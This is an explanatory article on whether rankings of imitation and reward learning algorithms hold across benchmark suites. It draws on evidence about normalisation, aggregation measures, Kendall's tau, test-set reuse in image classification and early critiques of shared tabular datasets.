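# Do rankings of reward and imitation learning algorithms hold across benchmark suites?

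## How imitation and reward learning algorithms are ranked

In imitation learning, a program learns how to act from recorded demonstrations of a task. In reward learning, the program first uses demonstrations, or people's comparisons of behaviour, to infer a function that scores behaviour, and then learns to act in ways that score highly. Both methods produce a policy, a rule that maps the program's observations to its actions. Researchers use these methods when they cannot write the goal of a task as a formula, or when a formula would give too little guidance to learn from.

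Researchers choose between imitation and reward learning algorithms mostly by running them on a benchmark suite, a fixed collection of tasks, data and scoring rules, and ranking them by their combined scores. Anyone who picks a method for a new problem because it ranked first assumes that the ranking would hold on a different suite. This assumption is hard to check from published work alone. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) found that test environments and measures of success had multiplied without a common standard, making it difficult to compare methods across papers.

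### The main families of algorithms

Behavioural cloning (BC) is the simplest imitation learning algorithm. It trains a network to predict the action the expert took in each demonstrated situation. Its weakness is that errors compound, because one mistake can carry the policy into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the worst case in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the penalty at each step is at most 1 and the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert met, its total penalty over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

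The same paper proposes DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The partly trained policy acts, the expert labels the correct action in each situation it reached, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. The policy's performance gap to the expert then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the gap if the expert takes over afterwards. DAgger needs an expert available during training, so a table that lists it beside BC compares methods with different access to the expert.

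*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, while the policy learns by trial and error to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. GAIL needs no expert data beyond the initial demonstrations, but the policy must interact with the environment during training.

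AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed, keeps this contest and adds structure to the discriminator so that a reusable reward function comes out of it:

$$D = \frac{\exp f}{\exp f + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $g$ is the reward to keep, while $h$ absorbs what depends on the environment's dynamics. Fu and colleagues found that AIRL performed about as well as GAIL on ordinary tasks and much better when the environment's physics changed between learning the reward and using it. A benchmark suite without such a change cannot measure the advantage that motivated AIRL.

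People can also teach by choosing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Three processes ran side by side: the policy acted, people compared clips of what it did, and a network $\hat r$ learned to predict their choices. The network's predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

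$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_t^{(1)}}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_t^{(1)} + \exp \sum_t \hat r_t^{(2)}},$$

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. The policy trains to maximise $\hat r$. Christiano and colleagues also ran the experiment with a synthetic teacher, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. That is cheap and repeatable, which suits a benchmark, but such a teacher never gets tired or misreads a clip.

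These methods are usually compared with offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from a fixed dataset, but one with a reward at every step. It can therefore in principle improve on whoever produced the data, for instance by combining the good parts of several mediocre attempts. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) noted that earlier experiments had reached mixed conclusions about which approach is better, and worked out conditions under which offline reinforcement learning should win. With demonstrations from a perfect expert and no assumptions about the environment, neither beats the other in the worst case. Offline reinforcement learning has the advantage when rewards are sparse and only a few situations require exactly the expert's action, or when the data are noisy and the task is long. The ranking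 of the two therefore depends partly on the data in the suite.

### From training runs to a ranking

D4RL, the most widely used suite for offline methods, includes tasks with mazes, simulated walking robots, a robot hand and a kitchen. Each task comes with recorded behaviour from an expert, which may be a person, a trained policy, a script or a planner. The experimenter trains every algorithm on every task and measures the return, which is the total reward the trained policy collects in an episode.

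Training involves chance, so one run is not enough to judge an algorithm. Each run starts from a different random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers typically used 3 to 10 runs per task, largely because more would take too much computation.

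Returns on different tasks have different scales, so researchers convert each return $R$ into a normalised score,

$$x = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

which is 0 for a policy that acts at random and 1 for the expert. The word "expert" needs watching. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, a comparison of ten imitation and offline methods, set it to the average return of the demonstrations in each dataset. A score of 1 then means "as good as the data", however poor the data are. On Atari games the convention is to put an average human at 1.

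The last step combines the scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into one number. The mean is the obvious choice, but a few extreme tasks can dominate it. The median resists extremes, yet an algorithm could score zero on almost half the tasks without moving it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The interquartile mean (IQM) averages only the middle half of the scores:

$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(j)},$$

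where $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ are the scores sorted from lowest to highest and $n$ is a multiple of 4 (for other $n$ the cut-offs have to be rounded). The optimality gap measures the average shortfall from a target $\gamma$, usually 1, and gives no credit for exceeding it:

$$\mathrm{OG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,:\,x_j < \gamma} (\gamma - x_j).$$

Lower is better for the gap and higher for the others.

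A small published table shows how much rides on this choice. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, presented an open-source library of seven imitation and reward learning algorithms and tested four of them on five simulated robots. They trained each algorithm with five seeds per robot and reported the average return with a 95% confidence interval:

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
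|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 ± 22 | −272 ± 36 | −60 ± 59 | 1 ± 7 | −22 ± 63 |
| Expert | 2408 ± 110 | 3465 ± 162 | 2631 ± 19 | 298 ± 1 | 2673 ± 112 |
| GAIL | 2126 ± 119 | 3010 ± 157 | 2671 ± 27 | 294 ± 2 | 2643 ± 98 |
| AIRL | −110 ± 37 | 3444 ± 189 | 2675 ± 24 | 276 ± 6 | 722 ± 81 |
| BC | 1953 ± 123 | 3446 ± 130 | 2243 ± 20 | 283 ± 1 | 2512 ± 86 |
| DAgger | 2321 ± 127 | 4172 ± 104 | 442 ± 9 | 289 ± 2 | 2669 ± 110 |

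Normalising these averages and combining them across the five robots gives:

| | Mean | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| BC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| DAgger | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

(The IQM here is the average of the middle three of five task scores. Agarwal and colleagues would take the middle half of all 25 runs, which the table does not list.)

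On the same data, DAgger ranks third by the mean and the optimality gap but first by the IQM, because the IQM discards DAgger's severe failure on one robot, Hopper. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the order of well-known algorithms on a suite of 55 Atari games changed with the measure. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) instead ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks. Applied to the table above, this method also puts DAgger first, because DAgger wins on three of the five robots and its collapse on Hopper counts only as a fourth place.

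### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The standard measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of algorithms and ask whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ disagree among $k$ algorithms, with no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{k(k-1)/2}.$$

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

In the 2022 table, the order on Ant is DAgger, GAIL, BC, AIRL, and on HalfCheetah it is DAgger, BC, AIRL, GAIL. DAgger beats the other three on both robots, and BC beats AIRL on both, so four of the six pairs agree. The other two disagree because GAIL beats BC and AIRL on Ant but loses to both on HalfCheetah. Tau is $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$. On Hopper, the order is AIRL, GAIL, BC, DAgger. Only one pair, GAIL above BC, keeps its order from Ant, so tau between Ant and Hopper is $(1-5)/6 = -0.67$.

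Those figures are less solid than they look, because tau gives a narrow lead the same weight as a wide one. AIRL leads GAIL on Hopper by 2675 to 2671, with intervals of ±24 and ±27. A new set of seeds could easily reverse that lead, which would move Hopper's tau with Ant from −0.67 to −0.33. On HalfCheetah, BC leads AIRL by 2 points with intervals of more than 100, and swapping them would lower HalfCheetah's tau with Ant from 0.33 to 0. Tau is also coarse when there are few algorithms. Of the 24 ways to order four algorithms, 9 have a tau of 0.33 or higher with any given order, so values in that range can arise by chance.

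Some gaps in the table, such as those from DAgger's 442 on Hopper and AIRL's −110 on Ant, are far too wide to be seed noise. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that the original DAgger paper had not used Hopper, so the method might simply do badly there. They also noted that the AIRL paper had reported good results on its own modified Ant.

Both failures disappear in a later table, imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, which has ten runs per entry. There, DAgger scores 1.01 on Hopper and AIRL scores 0.98 on Ant, up from about 0.09. The order on Hopper is now DAgger, BC, GAIL, AIRL, the reverse of 2022, for a tau of −1. Some of these gaps are again tiny (DAgger leads BC by 0.008), but DAgger's rise from near the bottom of the scale to the top is too large to be explained by random seeds. imitation's *Release Notes* (2023) list newly tuned hyperparameters, the settings that an experimenter fixes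 before training, along with other changes to the code. The later table also uses new versions of all five robots, and on the new Hopper the best policies earn a reward of about 205, while the old expert earned 2631. Because the tuning, code and tasks all changed, the two tables don't show which change raised DAgger's score.

### Why two suites may disagree

Chance is the first explanation to rule out when rankings differ. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on a suite of 26 Atari games, then examined what a researcher with only a few runs would have concluded. They found that it took 50 to 100 runs to reduce the uncertainty in median scores to a useful level. They also concluded that a published ranking of two algorithms, DER and OTR, may well be the wrong way round.

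The tasks may also differ in ways that matter to the algorithms, both in the conditions that Kumar and colleagues derived and in smaller details. An episode in the standard Hopper ends when the robot falls, so the episode's length hints at how well the policy is doing. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes versions of such tasks that remove these hints, and the library's tables use those versions. An algorithm that benefits from the hint could rank high on the original suite and lower on the altered one, and both rankings would be correct.

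A third possible explanation is tuning and code, since two laboratories can run the same algorithm with different settings and get different results. Kumar and colleagues note that offline reinforcement learning beat BC on expert data in the published D4RL results, but another group reported much better scores for BC, and nobody could tell whether tuning explained the difference. In imitation learning, Hussenot and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the literature selects hyperparameters using the true reward, which a real user would not have. The resulting rankings partly reflect how much each method benefits from access to that reward.

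Finally, the methods may be adapted to one of the suites. Researchers tune methods on shared tests and publish what works there, so a popular suite can end up favouring the methods developed on it. This is a form of evaluation overfitting, which means doing well on an evaluation but not on the target distribution, the wider range of tasks the suite is supposed to sample.

More runs reduce the effect of chance on rankings, and a common tuning budget with shared code removes much of the difference between laboratories. It is harder to tell whether rankings change because the tasks really differ or because methods have adapted to a suite's particular tasks, since either would make a method look best on the suite it was developed on. The cleanest test is to rank the methods again on new tasks built the same way as the old ones. The ranking should hold if the methods merely suit that kind of task,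 but if they have adapted to the original tasks, those that adapted most should fall.

Researchers hold three views about what such tests would show. The first is that rankings survive heavy reuse of a test set because all methods' scores rise gradually together. The second is that researchers fit their methods to shared benchmarks, so a high rank on them partly reflects that fitting. The third is that there is no single ranking because different tasks favour different methods, so the choice of suite partly determines which method ranks first.

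## The view that rankings survive heavy reuse of a test set

The case for trusting rankings comes mostly from image classification, where a program has to name what a photograph shows. Its main defenders, Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Moritz Hardt and their colleagues, accept that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how often a model will be right on new photographs. But they argue that the order of the models is still a good guide, even after thousands of researchers have tuned against the same test set for a decade. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

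### How much overfitting the theory allows

Statistical theory gives little reason to expect this. Suppose a test set holds $n$ examples drawn at random, and call a model's error rate over all the examples that might have been drawn its true error. If the researcher fixed the model before looking at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test error is off by $\epsilon$ or more:

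$$P(|\text{test error} - \text{true error}| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

With $k$ such models, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2ke^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which grows like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. Extra models therefore cost very little. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the score of a single model lies within 1.4 percentage points of the truth, and the scores of 1,000 models all lie within 2.3.

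The calculation assumes that nobody chose a model in the light of earlier test results. Researchers do this constantly, because they read which methods scored well and build on them. The bound then has to cover every model they might have built if the earlier scores had come out differently. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count these possibilities. A score on $n$ examples can take $n+1$ values, so a researcher with a fixed rule for choosing the next model could arrive at up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different models by round $k$. Putting that number in place of $k$ gives

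$$\epsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{k\ln(n+1)}{2n}},$$

which is $\sqrt{k/n}$ apart from a slowly growing factor. For $k = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 0.32, or 32 percentage points. With the extra factor, the guarantee widens to 68 points and is useless.

A simple example shows that growth at this rate can happen. Suppose 1,000 models answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random. Reversing the answers of every model that scored below 50% makes each model slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and a majority vote of all 1,000 combines these small advantages. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set and 50% on any other questions, while the best single model would have scored under 52% on the test set. The gain is about a third of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

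Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that, by this reasoning, a test set could be essentially useless once the models outnumber its examples, as they do on popular datasets. Steven Salzberg had already raised this worry about shared datasets in the 1990s.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt the test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether it had happened. They made a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and one of 10,000 images for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Paid students had labelled the original CIFAR-10 images, and two of the researchers labelled the new ones. For ImageNet, they hired workers on Amazon's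 Mechanical Turk, as its makers had done.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was worth about five years of progress. Yet the order hardly moved, as these eight of the ImageNet models show:

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
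| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Only one of the 28 pairs changes order, so Kendall's tau is 0.93. That figure makes the benchmark look somewhat more reliable than it is, because most of these models are far apart in the full list. The new accuracies have intervals of about one point either way, and neighbouring models in the ranking often differ by less than that.

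Recht and colleagues argue against adaptation to the old test set as the cause of the drop in accuracy. Later models had more opportunity to adapt, so they should have lost the most accuracy if adaptation were the cause, but they lost the least. A straight line fits the CIFAR-10 results well, with new accuracy equal to 1.69 times the old minus 72.7, so a five-point lead on the old set becomes a lead of about eight points on the new one. For ImageNet the slope is 1.11.

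The slopes above 1 prove less than they seem to, because a harder test set also spreads out scores that had bunched up near 100%. A simple model from the same paper makes it possible to correct for this. Give each classifier a single skill $s$, and let the difficulty of the images follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The accuracy is then

$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

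where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two test sets differ only in average difficulty, every classifier should lose the same amount on the scale $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$. Converting the published accuracies of seven CIFAR-10 models to that scale gives losses between 0.42 and 0.47, with no trend from the worst model to the best. For the ImageNet models in the table, the loss is about 0.32 for the two weakest and 0.34 to 0.36 for the rest, a difference close to the sampling error. So the better models didn't become more robust, but there is little sign that adaptation had inflated their scores either.

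Recht and colleagues traced much of the drop in scores to another cause, the way the images were picked. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, differing in how often Mechanical Turk workers judged that an image belonged to its class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set for the images workers chose most often, and 11.8 points lower for the set that best matched the original's selection rates. On all three sets, accuracy still rose linearly with accuracy on the original test set.

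Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot detect adaptation that affected every model's score by roughly the same amount. Such adaptation would undermine the scores but would not change the ranking.

### Competitions, and why the worst case doesn't happen

A rebuilt test set always differs a little from the original. Kaggle competitions avoid that problem because the organisers randomly split one test set into a public part, which ranks entries during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, some with up to 35,000 entries. The scores nearly always matched. Even among the top 10% of entries in the largest competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores differed by only about one percentage point.

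Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers hadn't split the data randomly. In three others, the public or private part of the test set had only 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

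This is stronger evidence about scores than about rankings. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis because thousands of nearly tied entries will change places through noise alone.

Mania and colleagues argue that the worst case doesn't occur because the models are too similar. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, against the 62% they would expect if models with those accuracies made their mistakes independently. A test set that happens to favour one model therefore tends to favour the other, so trying the second adds little opportunity to overfit.

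Similarity between two models also directly makes their ranking more reliable. Their scores differ only because of images that exactly one of them gets right. If they agree on a share $a$ of the $n$ images, the standard error of the difference in scores is at most $\sqrt{(1-a)/n}$. With 10,000 images, this upper bound is 0.39 percentage points at 85% agreement and 0.62 at 62%.

Another explanation is that researchers mostly ignore a new result unless it beats the previous best, which limits what they learn from the test set. Avrim Blum and Hardt built this idea into a competition scoreboard called the Ladder. Arora and Zhang look instead at how little information a published method contains. They imagine an expert who has learned nothing since the test set was made, and count the bits needed to tell this expert how to rebuild the model. Anything researchers learned from the test set and used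 in the model has to fit into that message. For ResNet-152, they count 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on the counting method. These counts put an upper limit of 7.4% to 9.5% on the model's true error, compared with a measured error of 4.49% (counting an image as wrong only if five guesses all miss). That limit is far tighter than the worst-case bound, but much too loose to confirm ResNet-152's lead of 0.8 points over DenseNet-264.

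### Does the order hold on different data?

The evidence so far concerns new examples of the same task. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead built a dataset to be as unlike ImageNet as possible while matching its size. They chose 1,000 classes that aren't in ImageNet and selected web images whose captions resembled each class's dictionary definition, with nobody checking the labels. A classifier could identify which dataset an image came from 97% of the time.

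They then trained nine network designs from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They fixed an equal tuning budget for every design in advance so that they couldn't keep adjusting until the ImageNet ranking appeared. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but each design's improvement over AlexNet was almost the same on both (a correlation of 0.99).

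Salaudeen and Hardt's experiment is the most relevant of the image experiments to the choice between learning algorithms, because it ranked ways of training a model, as an imitation learning suite does. Recht and colleagues ranked models that had already been trained on ImageNet. But the nine designs Salaudeen and Hardt compared were milestones from a decade of rapid progress, so many of the gaps between them were wide. Salaudeen and Hardt also note that an earlier study by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, which retrained ImageNet models on other datasets, found that rankings matched less closely on smaller and older datasets. ImageNet's ranking may have carried over to other datasets because ImageNet is large and varied.

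Rankings of image models are also fairly insensitive to the scoring rule. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that they stay largely the same whether a model gets one guess or five. The ranking of DAgger and GAIL, by contrast, depended on how the scores were averaged. However, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared accuracy on the original labels with accuracy on corrected labels and found a weaker relationship among the stronger models. The two rose together linearly among the weaker half of the models, but among the stronger ones, gains on the original labels were a less reliable sign of better recognition.

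Language models are a harder test of this view, because their rankings often change between closely related tasks. Hardt's essay argues that this happens because some models have seen far more material resembling the test than others. The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same task data before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and without a separate training set. Rankings on two collections of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, disagreed before this training and agreed much better afterwards. Rankings that already matched still matched after the training.

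Imitation learning suites already equalise that kind of preparation, since every algorithm trains on the supplied demonstrations, but they often don't equalise tuning.

### Tuning directly on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing settings by test score, which breaks the textbook rule. They tested eight models on each of five benchmarks, with 30 rounds per model. In each round, they made a new random split of the data, trained the model with 30 random settings and picked the best setting twice, once by its score on a validation set (data kept aside for tuning) and once by its score on the test set. This took 36,000 training runs in total.

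Tuning on the test set raised scores slightly on every benchmark. The average gain was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, where both methods picked the same setting in 48% of rounds, and 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The ranking was identical on three of the five benchmarks. On each of the other two, two adjacent entries swapped places, and the gap between them was far smaller than the noise from run to run.

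This result depends on every model being tuned on the same data. On MRPC, DistilBERT scores 81.3% when tuned on validation data and 82.7% when tuned on the test set. If only DistilBERT had been tuned on the test set, it would have moved from eighth and last place to sixth. Some methods may also gain more from tuning than others. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined how often a search ends with settings that do worse on new data than settings it had already found. About 60% of searches showed no such loss, but neural networks were more prone to it than most other methods.

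Fregonara and colleagues list further limits. Random search doesn't learn from earlier results, while people and more advanced search programs do. One search with 30 settings also differs greatly from a research field that uses the same test set for years to choose designs and decide what to publish.

### From images to control tasks

Different control suites contain different tasks, so a claim that a ranking holds across suites is a claim about new tasks. The $n$ in the bounds is then the number of tasks rather than the number of photographs, and a control suite may have only a dozen. Suppose those twelve were a random sample and normalised scores ran from 0 to 1. The bound for algorithms fixed in advance would be ±0.39 for one algorithm and ±0.50 for ten. These are worst-case figures, but if an algorithm's score varies between tasks with a more ordinary standard deviation of 0.3, its average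 over twelve tasks still has a standard error of about 0.09. By comparison, GAIL's average lead over behavioural cloning was 0.03 in the 2022 results from the *imitation* library. The tasks aren't a random sample either, because designers pick ones that are available, practical to run and neither trivial nor impossible.

Researchers can overfit to a benchmark's tasks however many episodes they run. A simulator can produce unlimited new starting positions, so evaluating on enough of them prevents overfitting to particular episodes, the way one might overfit to particular photographs. But the same unlimited access lets a researcher try thousands of variants on the Hopper robot and find out exactly what suits Hopper. The Kaggle competition with 4,000 recordings from seven people is a close parallel, with tasks in place of people. Kaggle kept a private test set, however, whereas a suite such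 as D4RL publishes all its tasks.

Similarity between algorithms may also offer less protection here. Image classifiers tend to fail on the same photographs, so a single skill number describes them well. If one number described imitation learning algorithms, their order would be the same on every robot, apart from noise. In the 2022 results, the order varied widely. DAgger was best on Ant and worst on Hopper, although its failure on Hopper did not appear in the later benchmark and may not have been caused by the algorithm itself.

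The image results still make it less likely that reuse alone has changed the order of methods whose scores on a suite's own tasks differ widely, provided that everyone tuned with similar effort. ImageNot also shows that a ranking can hold after a drastic change of data, but the task in both datasets was to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A walking robot and a robot hand, by contrast, differ in what the policy observes, how it can move and how quickly a mistake becomes unrecoverable.

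Hardt also says that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking for language models. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes, and adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders. Control suites are smaller, but they also combine different tasks into one ranking.

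## The view that shared datasets mislead the field that shares them

The opposite view predates ImageNet and comes from research on tabular data. Each row of a table describes one case, such as a patient or a mushroom, and a program called a classifier predicts the case's class from the other columns. The University of California at Irvine collected such tables in the UCI repository, and for decades researchers compared classifiers on a selection of them. Critics in the 1990s argued that classifiers won these comparisons more because of chance and researchers' familiarity with the tables than because of better methods.

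### How far one attribute goes

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, compared two programs on 16 datasets, 14 from the repository and two altered versions of these. C4, a leading program of the time, builds decision trees, which classify a case by a branching series of questions about its attributes. 1R uses only one attribute, whichever best predicts the class in the training data. Holte trained both programs on a random two thirds of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and averaged the accuracy over 25 such splits. These are eight of the results, with the average for all 16:

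| Dataset | Always guessing the most common class (%) | 1R (%) | C4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Glass | 35.5 | 53.8 | 63.2 |
| Hypothyroid | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Iris | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Heart disease | 54.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Average of all 16 | 60.0 | 80.2 | 85.9 |

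C4's average lead over rules that use a single attribute is 5.7 points, but the chess and soybean datasets account for more than half of it. On the other 14 datasets, the lead averages 3.1 points. The single-attribute rules achieve 20 of the 26 points that C4 gains over always guessing the most common class.

Crude and good methods score almost the same on datasets like these, so the datasets can hardly rank the methods in between. Iris has 150 flowers, and each test set contains 50 of them, so one flower changes the score by two percentage points. The two programs differed by 0.3. Some robot tasks have the same weakness. In the 2022 results from the *imitation* library, all four algorithms earned between 276 and 294 on Swimmer, close to the expert's 298.

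Holte also collected the accuracies that other researchers had published on these datasets. Except on the chess dataset, the accuracy of a one-attribute rule predicted the median published accuracy to within 1.3 points on average. Published accuracy therefore depended much more on how hard the dataset was than on the method.

Cohen (1995), in *Bounding Performance*, suggested two explanations. Most real problems may resemble these datasets, in which case sophisticated methods gain only two or three points of accuracy anywhere. Or the best programs may already be close to the highest accuracy these datasets allow, which Cohen put at roughly 87%, and harder datasets would show larger differences between them. The estimate of two or three points is too low, however, because Cohen took it from a version of 1R that chooses its rule using the test set, and the real 1R trailed by almost six points.

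Elomaa (1994), in *In Defense of C4.5*, replied that the difference was small in absolute terms but still significant. The hypothyroid results support this, since C4 misclassified 0.9% of cases and the simpler program, 1R, misclassified 2.8%, about three times as many. C4 was also ahead on all 16 datasets. If the programs were equally good and the datasets independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 65,536, though a few of the datasets are related, so the real odds are somewhat less extreme. Holte's study is good evidence that these datasets shrink the differences between methods, but it doesn't show that they rank methods wrongly.

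### How chance produces winners

Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, explained how a wrong order could get into the literature. One study had tested 14 variants of several algorithms on 11 datasets, comparing each with a default classifier. It counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. That makes 154 comparisons. If no variant really differed from the default, the expected number of significant results would still be

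$$154 \times 0.05 = 7.7,$$

and the probability of at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{154} = 0.9996.$$

Each comparison would have to meet a threshold of about 0.0003 to bring that probability down to 5%. The 99.96% is calculated as if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because the variants share the same data. The expected 7.7 does not depend on independence.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole field. Suppose 100 groups separately compare algorithms A and B, which are equally accurate over all possible datasets. About five groups will find a significant difference at the 5% level, and about one at the 1% level. Those groups publish, while the others move on. Salzberg called such comparisons "community experiments".

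Drug researchers guard against such accidents by repeating a trial on new patients. Rerunning an algorithm on a fixed dataset only gives the same result, and dividing the dataset differently into training and test cases doesn't help much, since the cases are the same. Salzberg concluded that replication needs new data. Researchers later collected such data when they rebuilt ImageNet's test set.

Tuning adds to the number of experiments, because every adjustment is another one. A researcher who tries ten settings should use a significance threshold of about 0.005 instead of 0.05, yet few keep count. Salzberg cited a survey by Arthur Flexer in which only 3 of 43 studies of neural networks had used separate data for tuning. The remedy is to tune on part of the training data and leave the test set alone until the end. But this only addresses the researcher's own tuning. An algorithm taken from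 the literature may already have been tuned for years on the same public datasets, to an extent nobody knows.

### Publication inflates margins, and tuning can change the order

Selective publication and repeated tuning affect a ranking differently. Suppose many groups compare A and B, and A is better by one standard error of a typical comparison. About 17% of the groups will find a significant lead for A, and only about 0.15% will find one for B. If only the significant results are published, about 99% of them will have the order right, but the average published lead for A will be about 2.5 times the true one. Selective publication therefore mainly inflates margins. It can produce a false order only among methods that are nearly tied, and even then chance results should favour A about as often as B, unless the groups publishing them all have a stake in the same method.

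Tuning raises a method's score on the shared datasets, so anyone who reruns the tuned method also gets the higher score. The ranking can change if researchers tune only one method, but it mostly stays the same if they tune every method equally, as Fregonara and colleagues found when they tuned directly on test sets. Drummond wrote in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that researchers typically tuned their own algorithm carefully and ran its rival on default settings, which Eamonn Keogh called "crippling the strawman".

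Salzberg also described a subtler bias that can arise without deliberate tuning. Researchers who know the public datasets will design algorithms to handle the missing values or outliers in them, even if other problems don't have these features. A separate tuning set cannot prevent this. This bias is the closest Salzberg's paper comes to describing adaptation by a whole community. It can also change a ranking, because the resulting methods improve on familiar datasets but not elsewhere.

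*Is the UCI Repository Useful for Data Mining?* (Soares, 2003), the one direct test from this period, compared the relative performance of algorithms on UCI datasets with their relative performance on "real world" data. The results did not support the critics' fear that knowledge from the repository was mostly useless outside it, and a version of the test designed to detect overfitting by developers found none. Comparing overall distributions could miss a few swaps in rank between algorithms with similar performance, but the results make a wholesale distortion of the rankings less likely.

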